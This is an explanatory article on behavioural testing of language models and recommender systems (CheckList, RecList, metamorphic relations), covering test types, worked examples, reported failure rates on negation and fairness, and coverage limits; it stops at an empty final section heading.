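# Checklists of behavioural tests for language and recommender systems: what they catch and what they assume

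## What is a behavioural test, and what does accuracy leave out?

A behavioural test checks a system's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside the system. A tester writes the inputs, states what the output should be for each, runs the system, and counts how often the actual output differs. The collection of such tests for one system is called a checklist, or test suite. The method comes from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented it for systems that process language, under the name CheckList. *Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) extended it to systems that recommend products or films, under the name RecList.

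Both groups were dissatisfied with the usual way of judging such systems, which is to report a single score on data kept back from training. A system can score well this way and still get very simple things wrong.

### How developers normally score a system

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier marks a review as positive, negative or neutral, and a hate speech classifier marks a post as hateful or not. The classifier computes a probability for every label and predicts the most probable one. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled, adjusting it until its predictions mostly match those labels.

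A recommender takes what a user has looked at or bought and returns a ranked list of items. Chia and colleagues describe three common uses: suggesting similar items (more running shoes for someone looking at running shoes), suggesting complementary items (a cable for someone who has just put a television in the cart), and predicting the next item in a browsing session.

To measure held-out accuracy, developers set aside part of their labelled data before training, usually at random. After training, they run the classifier on that part and divide the number of correct predictions by the number of examples. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) scored a sentiment classifier on 436 held-out sentences from film reviews. It classified 400 of them correctly, an accuracy of 91.74%. For a recommender, developers typically hide an item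 that the user chose and count how often it appears among the top ten suggestions. This score is called the hit rate at ten.

Measuring accuracy on a test set takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it puts two systems on the same scale. Luz de Araujo and Roth grant that accuracy may be a good measure of average performance when the test set is large and varied. Their complaint is about the worst cases, which an average can easily hide.

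### Where the number misleads

A random split gives developers held-out data with the same gaps as the training data. Suppose nearly every post that mentions Muslims in a collection of social media posts is hateful. A classifier that marks any post containing the word as hateful will do well in training and just as well on held-out posts from the same collection, but it will also flag a harmless sentence such as "We are a group of Muslims". *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) describes this danger for hate speech detection, where earlier research had found classifiers oversensitive to the names of groups. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem with negation. Two sentiment classifiers were over 91% accurate on held-out sentences containing a negation but still failed simple tests of it.

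Researchers have long worried that random splits can give optimistic estimates and that shortcuts in the data conceal failures. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists both among the recurring concerns in its review of 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024.

With large language models, it has become hard to establish that the test data were kept out of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four "base" models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it continue writing past its answer, and compared what it wrote with the rest of the test set. One model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known set of programming exercises, including the reference solutions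 and, in one case, a typing error. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it went from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, but the original average did not measure performance on unseen questions.

Even with clean data, a single accuracy score doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reviews contain a negation. A classifier that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right is 95% accurate. A classifier that makes 50 mistakes at random is also 95% accurate, so the score can't help a company choose between them. Chia and colleagues found a real example when they compared two recommenders on data from a sportswear shop. The hit rates were nearly identical, at 0.197 and 0.199. But when they reported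 results separately for subsets of the data, called slices, the first recommender did 40% better on rarely viewed items and the second did 200% better on the most viewed ones.

### Testing from the outside

Software engineers call the alternative black-box testing. *Black box testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a method that examines what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings". Electropedia's *black-box testing* (2015), part of the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as testing in which testers choose cases using only their knowledge of the functional specification, the document that describes what the product should do.

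Unlike ordinary software such as a payroll program, a trained classifier generally has no specification. Its developers supplied examples instead of rules, and nobody wrote down what it should do with a phrase like "not bad". Whoever writes a behavioural test is therefore also writing a small piece of the missing specification. But the method works on any system that accepts inputs and gives outputs, including commercial services whose code and training data the tester will never see.

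Testers arrange behavioural tests in a hierarchy of capabilities, functionalities and test cases. Capabilities are broad groups such as negation or fairness. Each capability contains several functionalities, which are specific behaviours such as "a negated positive statement is negative". Each functionality has its own test cases, such as the input "The movie was not good" with the expected label "negative". Testers have to judge how finely to divide the behaviours. Röttger and colleagues treat hate expressed with profanity and harmless profanity as two functionalities within one group, because a classifier might handle one correctly and not the other.

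### Three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish three types of test, and Luz de Araujo and Roth give them a common formal definition. A test case is a pair $(X, b)$. $X$ is a list of one or more inputs, which the system turns into a list of outputs $\hat{Y}$, with one set of label probabilities per input. The expectation function $b$ takes those outputs and returns 1 if the system behaved as expected and 0 otherwise. The three types differ in what $b$ compares.

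In a minimum functionality test, $X$ contains a single input with a known correct label $y$, and $b = 1$ when the predicted label equals $y$.

In an invariance test, $X$ holds an original input $x_0$ and one or more altered versions $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The alteration should make no difference, so $b = 1$ when the model predicts the same label for every altered version as for $x_0$.

A directional expectation test also compares an original with altered versions, but the alteration should move the output in a known direction. The tester chooses a comparison $\delta$ that returns 1 when a pair of outputs meets this expectation, and $b = 1$ when every pair does. For example, if adding an insult to a message should never make it look more positive, then $\delta(\hat{y}_0, \hat{y}_i) = 1$ whenever the probability of "positive" for $x_i$ is no higher than for $x_0$.

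The pass rate of a functionality $F$ is the mean of $b$ over its test cases:

$$s_F = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{(X,b) \in F} b(\hat{Y})$$

The failure rate is $1 - s_F$.

Here is a small suite for an imaginary two-label classifier that predicts "positive" whenever that label's probability is above 0.5. All the predictions are invented.

| Test type | Input | Expectation | Probability of "positive" | $b$ |
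|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | I didn't love the food. | negative | 0.30 | 1 |
| Minimum functionality | I didn't like the food. | negative | 0.12 | 1 |
| Minimum functionality | I can't say I love the food. | negative | 0.81 | 0 |
| Minimum functionality | I can't say I like the food. | negative | 0.64 | 0 |
| Invariance | I do not like Mary's favourite movie. (Mary → Maria) | same label | 0.20 → 0.22 | 1 |
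| Invariance | Erin was kind at the gate. (Erin → Sharon) | same label | 0.90 → 0.84 | 1 |
| Invariance | Thanks to Sean, we waited two hours. (Sean → Jon) | same label | 0.46 → 0.53 | 0 |
| Invariance | Anna sorted out my refund. (Anna → Fatima) | same label | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0 |
| Directional | The flight left an hour late. (+ "You are lame.") | no more positive | 0.15 → 0.06 | 1 |
| Directional | Great trip yesterday. (+ "You are lame.") | no more positive | 0.97 → 0.71 | 1 |
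| Directional | My bag came out last. (+ "You are lame.") | no more positive | 0.33 → 0.33 | 1 |
| Directional | Boarding now. (+ "You are lame.") | no more positive | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0 |

The four negation sentences come from one template, "I {negation} {verb} the food", filled with two negations and two verbs. Two of the four fail, a failure rate of 50%. Both failures involve "can't say I", so a developer could start by investigating that phrase. The invariance test also has a failure rate of 50% (2/4), and the directional test has a failure rate of 25% (1/4).

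These figures depend on how strictly the tester writes the expectation. In their own invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. Under that rule, the sentence about Sean passes because its probability moved by only 0.07, and the invariance failure rate drops to 25% without any change in the classifier.

A worse problem with this suite is that a classifier that always answered "negative" with the same probability would pass all twelve cases. A classifier that ignores its input passes any invariance test, and every labelled case in the table has the same right answer. Röttger and colleagues guard against this by building each non-hateful test case as a minimal change to a hateful one, so that no constant answer is right for both. Directional tests can also be too easy to pass. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that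 their sentiment classifier's average confidence on the test suite was 0.97, which left almost no room to fail some tests of the form "should not become more confident".

### Testing without the right answers

Minimum functionality tests need correct labels, though a template lets the tester supply one label for hundreds of sentences at once. The other two types don't need labels. A tester can tell that replacing Sean with Jon in "Thanks to Sean, we waited two hours" should not change the model's answer, without deciding whether the sentence is positive or negative. Testers can therefore create these tests by automatically altering any unlabelled text, such as messages sent to an airline.

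The idea is older than its use on language systems. In software testing, an oracle is whatever testers use to determine the correct output, and often they don't have one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link can be travelled in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If the program gives two different lengths, the tester knows it has a fault without knowing the right length.

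Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

For the names test, $R_i$ says that $x_2$ is $x_1$ with one person's name exchanged for another, and $R_o$ says that $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from the research literature and tried 36 of them on three language models from 2023 and 2024, in about 560,000 test runs. On average, the relation failed in 18% of runs. Their data had labels, so they could also see what relation tests and accuracy tests each missed. In about 11% of cases, the relation failed although the model's original answer was correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would have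 recorded a success. In roughly a quarter of cases, the relation held although the original answer was wrong, so the relation tests missed mistakes that the model made consistently.

A test that needs no labels still needs human judgement, because someone has to state what should stay the same, and that statement can be false. Replacing "Pavarotti" with "Peter" in "He sings like Pavarotti" changes the sentiment, so a test that expects the same answer will wrongly report a fault when the classifier correctly changes its answer. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were true faults. Chen and colleagues said at the outset that the technique generally requires knowledge of the problem domain, and in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still count the effort of identifying good relations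 among the main obstacles to its wider use.

### Two senses of coverage

The "coverage" of a test suite can mean two things, which are easy to confuse. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the sentiment suite published with CheckList tests for invariance to people's names but not to organisations' names, although it is just as valid to expect both.

If the list of people's names contained only common English ones, coverage within the functionality would be poor, because the test cases would not represent all the inputs to which the expectation applies. The tester could fix this by adding names from elsewhere. The missing test for organisations is a gap in the checklist itself, which more people's names would not fill. A classifier could pass every test in the suite and still classify a complaint differently depending on which company the complaint mentions.

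Luz de Araujo and Roth write $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of functionalities the suite tests and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all those that matter. They call $\mathcal{P}$ hypothetical, and it has to be, because a tester who could list all its members would test them all. So nobody can count what share of $\mathcal{P}$ a suite covers.

A behavioural test can only check what someone thought to specify. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their list of capabilities is "not exhaustive" and ask users to add their own. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which proposes a way to discover hypotheses about model behaviour automatically, notes that in CheckList and similar frameworks the hypotheses "still need to be specified ahead of time". Chia and colleagues open their paper with a joke about this problem, in which a test engineer walks into a bar and orders a beer, zero beers,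 a lizard and minus one beers. The first real customer then asks where the bathroom is, and the bar bursts into flames. The value of a checklist therefore depends on how its authors learn what belongs on it and whether they can find out what they left off.

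## What does CheckList test in a language system, and what has it found?

CheckList gives testers a list to start from, so they don't have to think of everything themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a grid with ten capabilities as rows and the three types of test as columns, and asked testers to fill as many cells as they could. A cell can hold several tests or none. The researchers also released software that turns one example sentence into hundreds, and used it to test commercial systems of the time.

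### The grid

| Capability | What the tester checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "This was a good flight" is positive |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms and categories | "More vocal" means "more outspoken" |
| Robustness | Typing errors and irrelevant additions | "thanks" → "thakns" changes nothing |
| Named entities | People, places and organisations | "Cuba" → "Canada" leaves the sentiment alone |
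| Fairness | Treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Temporal order | What came first and what holds now | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "Not" and its relatives | "The food is not poor" isn't negative |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "His family" and "her family" differ |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | Sean hurting Ethan isn't Ethan hurting Sean |
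| Logic | Consistency between answers | If A duplicates B, then B duplicates A |

The rows apply to most language tasks, but the expected result can change with the task. For a sentiment classifier, the named-entity row gives an invariance test, since replacing "England" with "Turkey" in a tweet should not change its sentiment. For a system that detects duplicate questions, the row gives a directional test, since making that replacement in only one of two duplicate questions about population should make them different questions. Testers can write their own rows for a narrower task, as Röttger and colleagues did for hate speech in HateCheck.

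A CheckList grid can have empty cells. In the one published for Google's sentiment service, the negation row has only a minimum functionality test, which the service failed on 76.4% of sentences like "I didn't love the food". The cells for invariance and directional tests are blank. An invariance test would make little sense there, because inserting "not" normally changes the meaning. A directional test of negation is possible, and researchers have since used one on large language models.

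### Building one test from start to finish

Suppose an airline wants to test whether its sentiment classifier handles a negation at the end of a sentence. The tester picks the cell for negation and minimum functionality and borrows an example from CheckList: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

The tester then has to state which labels count as correct. The sentence isn't quite praise, so Ribeiro and colleagues accept "positive" or "neutral" and count only "negative" as a failure.

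Next, the tester replaces the words that could vary with slots:

> I {expected} the {thing} would be {negative adjective}, but it wasn't.

Each slot needs a list of words, and CheckList includes a masked language model to suggest them. The model predicts a missing word from the words around it. Given "I really ___ the flight", the model (RoBERTa, from 2019) suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists, which other tests can reuse. The software also comes with lists of names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. The tester still has to think of the sentence, though later tools, such as AdaTest, have a language model propose whole tests.

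The software then generates every combination of the listed words, known as the Cartesian product of the lists. For lists $L_1, \dots, L_k$, the number of test cases is

$$N = |L_1| \times |L_2| \times \dots \times |L_k|$$

With three opening verbs ("thought", "feared", "expected"), eight things and ten adjectives, the airline gets $3 \times 8 \times 10 = 240$ sentences from 21 words. It should read a few before going on, because if the list of things includes "seats", 30 sentences will be ungrammatical, such as "the seats would be awful, but it wasn't".

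Finally, the tester runs the classifier and counts the failures. Suppose it labels 216 of the sentences negative, a failure rate of 90%. The tester can then sort the results by slot. If the 24 passes are exactly the sentences with the adjective "boring", the next step is to try "The flight was boring", because a classifier that treats "boring" as neutral would pass those 24 cases without handling the negation.

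The example also shows a limit of templates. The 240 sentences vary in wording but all have the same structure, so the results are weak evidence of how a system handles negation in other kinds of sentence. Testers can get more natural variety by altering existing text, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with tweets to airlines. An alteration that works on any tweet is harder to design than a template, but it produces many cases at once.

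### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and got similar results the following April. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are general language models trained further on film reviews. Their accuracy on held-out reviews was 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives some of the failure rates, in per cent.

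| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("…would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words after the negation ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that…") | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Changed opinion ("I used to hate…") | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
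| Author against others ("Some people hate you, but I…") | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Insult added to a tweet | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Place name exchanged | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Random link or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

All three services got almost every sentence wrong when the negation came at the end. The most emotional word in these sentences suggests the wrong answer, so a classifier that responded to "awful" and ignored "wasn't" would fail every time. Failure rates this close to 100% therefore look more like a missing skill than occasional confusion.

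Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this problem with negation in the research models. About 18% of the held-out film reviews contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly, yet it failed 84.8% of the test sentences with a negation at the end. Both figures can be true because a review can contain a "not" that doesn't affect its overall verdict, whereas the negation in the test sentences determines the correct label.

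The evidence against RoBERTa is weaker. It was 93.9% accurate on reviews with a negation and passed most of the simple negation tests, having real trouble only when other words separated the negation from the word it negated. It failed 95.4% of the cases in another test, in which negated neutral sentences, such as "This aircraft is not private", should stay neutral. But that failure rate mostly reflects the lack of a neutral label in its training data, which contained only positive and negative reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds.

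The two research models did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require a neutral answer. This is surprising because the companies advertised their services for social media and regularly corrected them after customer feedback, while the research models had learned sentiment from film reviews.

All three services passed the fairness tests, labelling sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral every time. One of the research models labelled such sentences negative whenever the person was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when the person was Asian or straight. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that the services' passes showed only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Other researchers later found failures on capabilities where models had passed CheckList's tests.

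### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for this were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate, better than people on the same benchmark. In CheckList's tests, however, BERT failed 61.8% of the pairs that differed only in using "is" or "used to be", and RoBERTa failed 96.8%. When one question was the passive form of the other ("Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"), BERT failed 65.8% of the pairs and RoBERTa failed 98.6%.

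The two models also made different mistakes, although their accuracies were only 0.2 points apart. BERT always wrongly treated someone's life before becoming an agent as the same topic as their life after becoming one, while RoBERTa never did.

For the third task, a larger version of BERT read a short passage and answered a question about it. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on the standard benchmark, where the score measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it passages such as "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor. It named the wrong person every time, answering "Mark" in this example. Random guessing between the two people would be right half the time, so the model was evidently answering the question as if the "not" weren't there.

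Templates also make it easy to compare groups of cases. One passage had the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", followed by the question "Who is a doctor?" When the doctor was a woman, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. The pattern flipped for "secretary", where the model wrongly chose the woman in 60.5% of cases and the man in 4.0%. On its own, the average of these four figures, 39%, would look like ordinary trouble with negation.

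### Does the list help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues had designed the method and spent a long time on it when they got these results, so they ran two studies to see whether others would benefit from it.

In the first, the researchers spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested its service more thoroughly than most. It had in-house tests for negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever it fixed a fault. The researchers explained CheckList and helped with the programming, but didn't reveal their own tests. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20.

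Many of the team's tests matched what the researchers had already tried, but some were new, such as tests of hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team also proposed capabilities that weren't on the list, including sentiment that depends on what customers take for granted, as in "There was no AC". The team found many faults it hadn't known about and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't say how many faults there were, and nobody checked what the team would have found in five hours of testing without CheckList.

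The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience of language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test the BERT model for duplicate questions. Only one had worked on that task before. Six received no further guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions plus the template software and its word suggestions. To save time, everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. Participants then rated each failure they had found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (so severe that no model with it should be in use), and the researchers counted bugs rated 3 or higher as serious. The table gives averages per person.

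| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 additional serious bugs. The software accounts for the other 0.7, even though it multiplied the number of cases per test by about forty. People who had only the list wrote more tests than people without guidance, and 54% of their tests revealed a serious bug, compared with about 38%. The unaided participants mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typing errors. They were capable of writing tests for time or pronouns, but apparently didn't think of it.

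Templates were of some use, since the researchers noticed that people without them sometimes tested the right thing but missed the fault because they had tried too few sentences. But with six people per group, the experiment can't establish how much templates add. Participants found 5.5 ± 1.7 serious bugs with the list alone and 6.2 ± 0.9 with templates, so the two groups overlap. The gap between either group and the unaided one (2.2 ± 1.2) is much larger.

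The severity ratings are less reliable because participants graded the bugs they had found themselves. Another person, who had written no tests, rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals, which supports the ratings but adds only one more opinion. The count also treats each failed test as a separate bug, so two tests that expose the same fault count twice. This BERT model had faults under most of the ten headings, so testing almost any unfamiliar row was likely to reveal one. The same list would probably find fewer faults in a better system.

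Even with these reservations, a few short descriptions more than doubled the range of capabilities that experienced people thought to test.

### What do such tests find in large language models?

The 2020 systems are now mainly of historical interest, but testers can run the same kinds of tests on a large language model by putting the task in the prompt.

The broadest attempt so far is the November 2025 study of metamorphic relations by Cho and colleagues. The failure rates were 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2. They varied more by task than by model, with rates of 12% for answering questions about a passage, 25% for sentiment analysis and 32% for identifying how two people or things in a text are related.

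Failure rates varied even more between relations, from 0% to 80%. Changing capital letters led to failures in 10% of runs, and simulated typing errors led to failures in 21%. Adding a negation, which should change the answer, led to failures in 27%. Swapping the two parties in a one-way relationship, which should reverse the answer, led to failures in 80%.

Not all of these are real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software that Cho and colleagues used, reports that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Some false alarms arose because the language model that made the alterations changed too much or too little. Others arose because the program that compared the answers missed that two differently worded answers were both acceptable, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. About 60% of the hand-checked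 sample were genuine faults. If that share held throughout, the true average failure rate would be nearer 11% than 18%.

Large language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, a complication that the original CheckList work didn't have to deal with. When Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, only 28% failed every time, and 62% failed in six or more of the ten runs. A single run is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a particular case passes or fails. It is also harder to know what to do about a failure. In ordinary software, a failing test leads the developer to a place in the code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), from the same research group, points out that the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere among billions of parameters.

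Models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 also fail tests of this kind. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash under headings much like CheckList's. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's pass rates on altered sentiment inputs were 84–88%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were 74–90%. On questions without a passage to consult, pass rates ranged from 60% to 88%.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 models on instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original 541 instructions. The researchers then made ten variants of each instruction by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail such as the number of words. They gave credit only if a model got all ten right. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%,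 a relative drop of 18.3%, but it was still the most reliable model tested.

Much of that fall comes from the scoring rule. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only $0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time. GPT-5 did better, which suggests that its failures cluster on certain instructions. Still, it got at least one version wrong for more than a fifth of the instructions.

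Evidence on whether larger models are steadier is mixed. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven downloadable models eight versions of 19 science problems. The steadiest, Qwen3-30B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases, and the least steady, gpt-oss-20b, in 27.0%. The paper concludes that larger models are more fragile, but its stability rates support this only for the Qwen models. In the other two families with two sizes, the larger model was steadier. The scores also measure how closely a solution's wording resembles a reference solution, and each model had only one random attempt per version, so some of the variation probably isn't due to the rewording.

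Some alterations have little effect on performance. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether a rewritten piece of program code still did the same thing. It performed similarly after irrelevant changes to the code, and added comments caused no errors. *LGMT* (2026), however, tested six language models on rewrites that preserve the logic of a problem and found the models especially inconsistent when the rewrite changed the symbols or the conclusion.

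Negation, the most striking failure of 2020, is still a problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions with the same meaning differs greatly depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the directional test missing from CheckList's negation row. They asked models paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" If the first answer is correct, the second should be different. Across text and image questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its correct answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. On text questions alone, the averages were 58% and 45%.

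Some of the repeated answers may be attempts to be helpful, since these questions are odd and a person might well assume that the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid" anyway. But in a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the failures look more like a faulty mechanism than a charitable reading of the question. Yoon and colleagues examined the model's internal workings and found that the "not" had the same kind of effect in failed cases as in successful ones, only weaker.

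They also found that models asked for a wrong answer tend to give the same one for each type of question. If a model's usual reply to "What is not the capital of…?" is "Paris", it will pass the test for Spain and most other countries but is likely to fail it for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that they compared, the model repeated the answer to the original question more often when that answer was also its usual reply. A tester who filled the template with a handful of countries but left out France could easily miss the fault.

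## How can a recommender be tested when there is no single right answer?

A tester of a sentiment classifier can write "The food is not poor" and know that "negative" is wrong. Testers can rarely be this sure about a recommender's output. If a shopper is looking at a pair of running shoes, dozens of other shoes would be reasonable suggestions, and no tester can say which ten belong on the list or in what order.

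Good answers also differ from shop to shop. Negation works the same way in film reviews as in complaints to airlines, so one CheckList suite could test three companies' sentiment services. But Chia and colleagues point out that the same running shoes can be popular in one shop and not in another, and that one shop may file them under "sneakers" and the other under "running shoes". RecList therefore supplies reusable code instead of fixed test cases. The tester connects a recommender and a shop's data and chooses the task (similar items, complementary items or the next item in a session). RecList then runs the tests that suit that task.

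### What a hit measures

Developers usually get round the lack of right answers by treating a user's behaviour as the answer. The hit rate does this by looking for the item that the user chose among the top ten suggestions. The mean reciprocal rank also gives credit for placing that hidden item high on the list:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden item's position in case $i$, and the term is zero if the item is missing from the list. If the hidden item comes first for one user, fourth for another and is missing from the third user's list, the hit rate is 2/3 and the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 \approx 0.42$.

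Both scores treat the logged item as the one right answer, but it is only what one person chose from what was on the screen that day. The person might have liked another item just as much, or regretted the purchase. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) makes this criticism of accuracy metrics in general, which take behaviour as the "ground truth for user satisfaction". A low hit rate is therefore hard to interpret. When Chia and colleagues tested three recommenders, even the best missed the hidden item in 80% of cases, and we can't tell from the hit rate how many of those lists were bad.

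### RecList's three kinds of test

RecList has its own three kinds of test, which don't correspond to CheckList's minimum functionality, invariance and directional tests.

One kind of test checks a relation that the task requires. Similar items should be interchangeable, so if one running shoe is a good substitute for another, the reverse should also hold. Complementary items often have a natural order. It makes sense to suggest a cable to someone buying a television, but not the reverse. Chia and colleagues suggest using prices to check this order. In the example below, for an imaginary electronics shop, the test passes ($b = 1$) if the top suggestion costs less than the item in the cart.

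| In the cart | Top suggestion | $b$ | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, £480 | Cable, £9 | 1 | Yes |
| Cable, £9 | Television, £480 | 0 | No |
| Camera, £620 | Memory card, £18 | 1 | Yes |
| Laptop, £700 | Laptop sleeve, £25 | 1 | Yes |
| Large television, £900 | Television, £480 | 1 | No |
| Printer, £55 | Ink cartridges, £62 | 0 | Yes |

The failure rate is 2/6, or 33%, but only one of the two failures is a real fault. The ink fails because it is expensive compared with the printer. The second television passes, although hardly anyone buying a television wants another one. The tester could catch that mistake by also requiring the two items to come from different categories, if the shop's categories are accurate. Price is only a stand-in for whether the second item goes with the first.

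Another kind of test measures how wrong a miss is. In an example from Chia and colleagues, two systems should have recommended the film "When Harry Met Sally", but one suggests "Terminator" and the other suggests "You've Got Mail". Both score zero hits, though the second made a reasonable mistake.

To tell such mistakes apart, RecList needs a measure of similarity between items. By default it uses prod2vec, a technique borrowed from language processing that treats a browsing session like a sentence and the products in it like words. Each product gets a vector (a list of numbers), and products that shoppers view in similar sessions end up with similar vectors. The distance between items $x$ and $y$ is

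$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If "You've Got Mail" were at a distance of 0.2 from the hidden film and "Terminator" at 0.9, the two misses would no longer look alike.

The remaining kind of test reports results by slice. For example, a retailer running a campaign for Nike shoes might accept slightly worse recommendations overall if people arriving at Nike pages get good ones.

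Most of these tests produce a measurement rather than a pass or a failure. To turn that measurement into a full behavioural test, someone has to decide what average distance is too large or how far results for two brands may differ.

### The shopping-cart experiment

Chia and colleagues tried the method on complementary recommendations for a sportswear shop. They compared Google's commercial recommendation service, an unnamed commercial service and a recommender built on prod2vec. They used one million product interactions from three months of 2019 for training and 2,500 cases from a separate period for testing.

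The prod2vec recommender and Google's had nearly equal hit rates (0.197 and 0.199), but prod2vec did better on rarely viewed items and Google's on the most viewed ones. The gap in their hit rates is about five hits in 2,500 cases, which could easily be due to chance. The third system's hit rate was 0.094. Results also varied by brand, and prod2vec was particularly good on Asics products, which made up for a slightly lower result on Nike. The researchers don't report how many test cases each slice contained, so some of these differences may rest on few examples.

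The misses also differed. For each one, the researchers compared how far the suggested item and the hidden item were from the item in the cart. Google's suggestions matched the true pattern more closely. In the examples the researchers examined, the prod2vec recommender often made the mistake of suggesting another product from the same category, such as a second television. This is perhaps unsurprising, since it was built to find products with similar vectors. The distance measure wasn't neutral either, because it used the same technique as one of the systems under test. Chia and colleagues say they did not intend to rank the systems, because cost and legal restrictions ruled out a perfect comparison.

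RecList also reports "coverage", the share of the shop's catalogue that a system recommends. It was 1.0% for the prod2vec recommender, 2.0% for Google's and 0.3% for the third. The documentation of Elliot, another software package for evaluating recommenders, likewise describes coverage as the percentage of items "that can ever be recommended". This figure does not measure how many of the important behaviours have a test.

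### What happened when people competed on such tests

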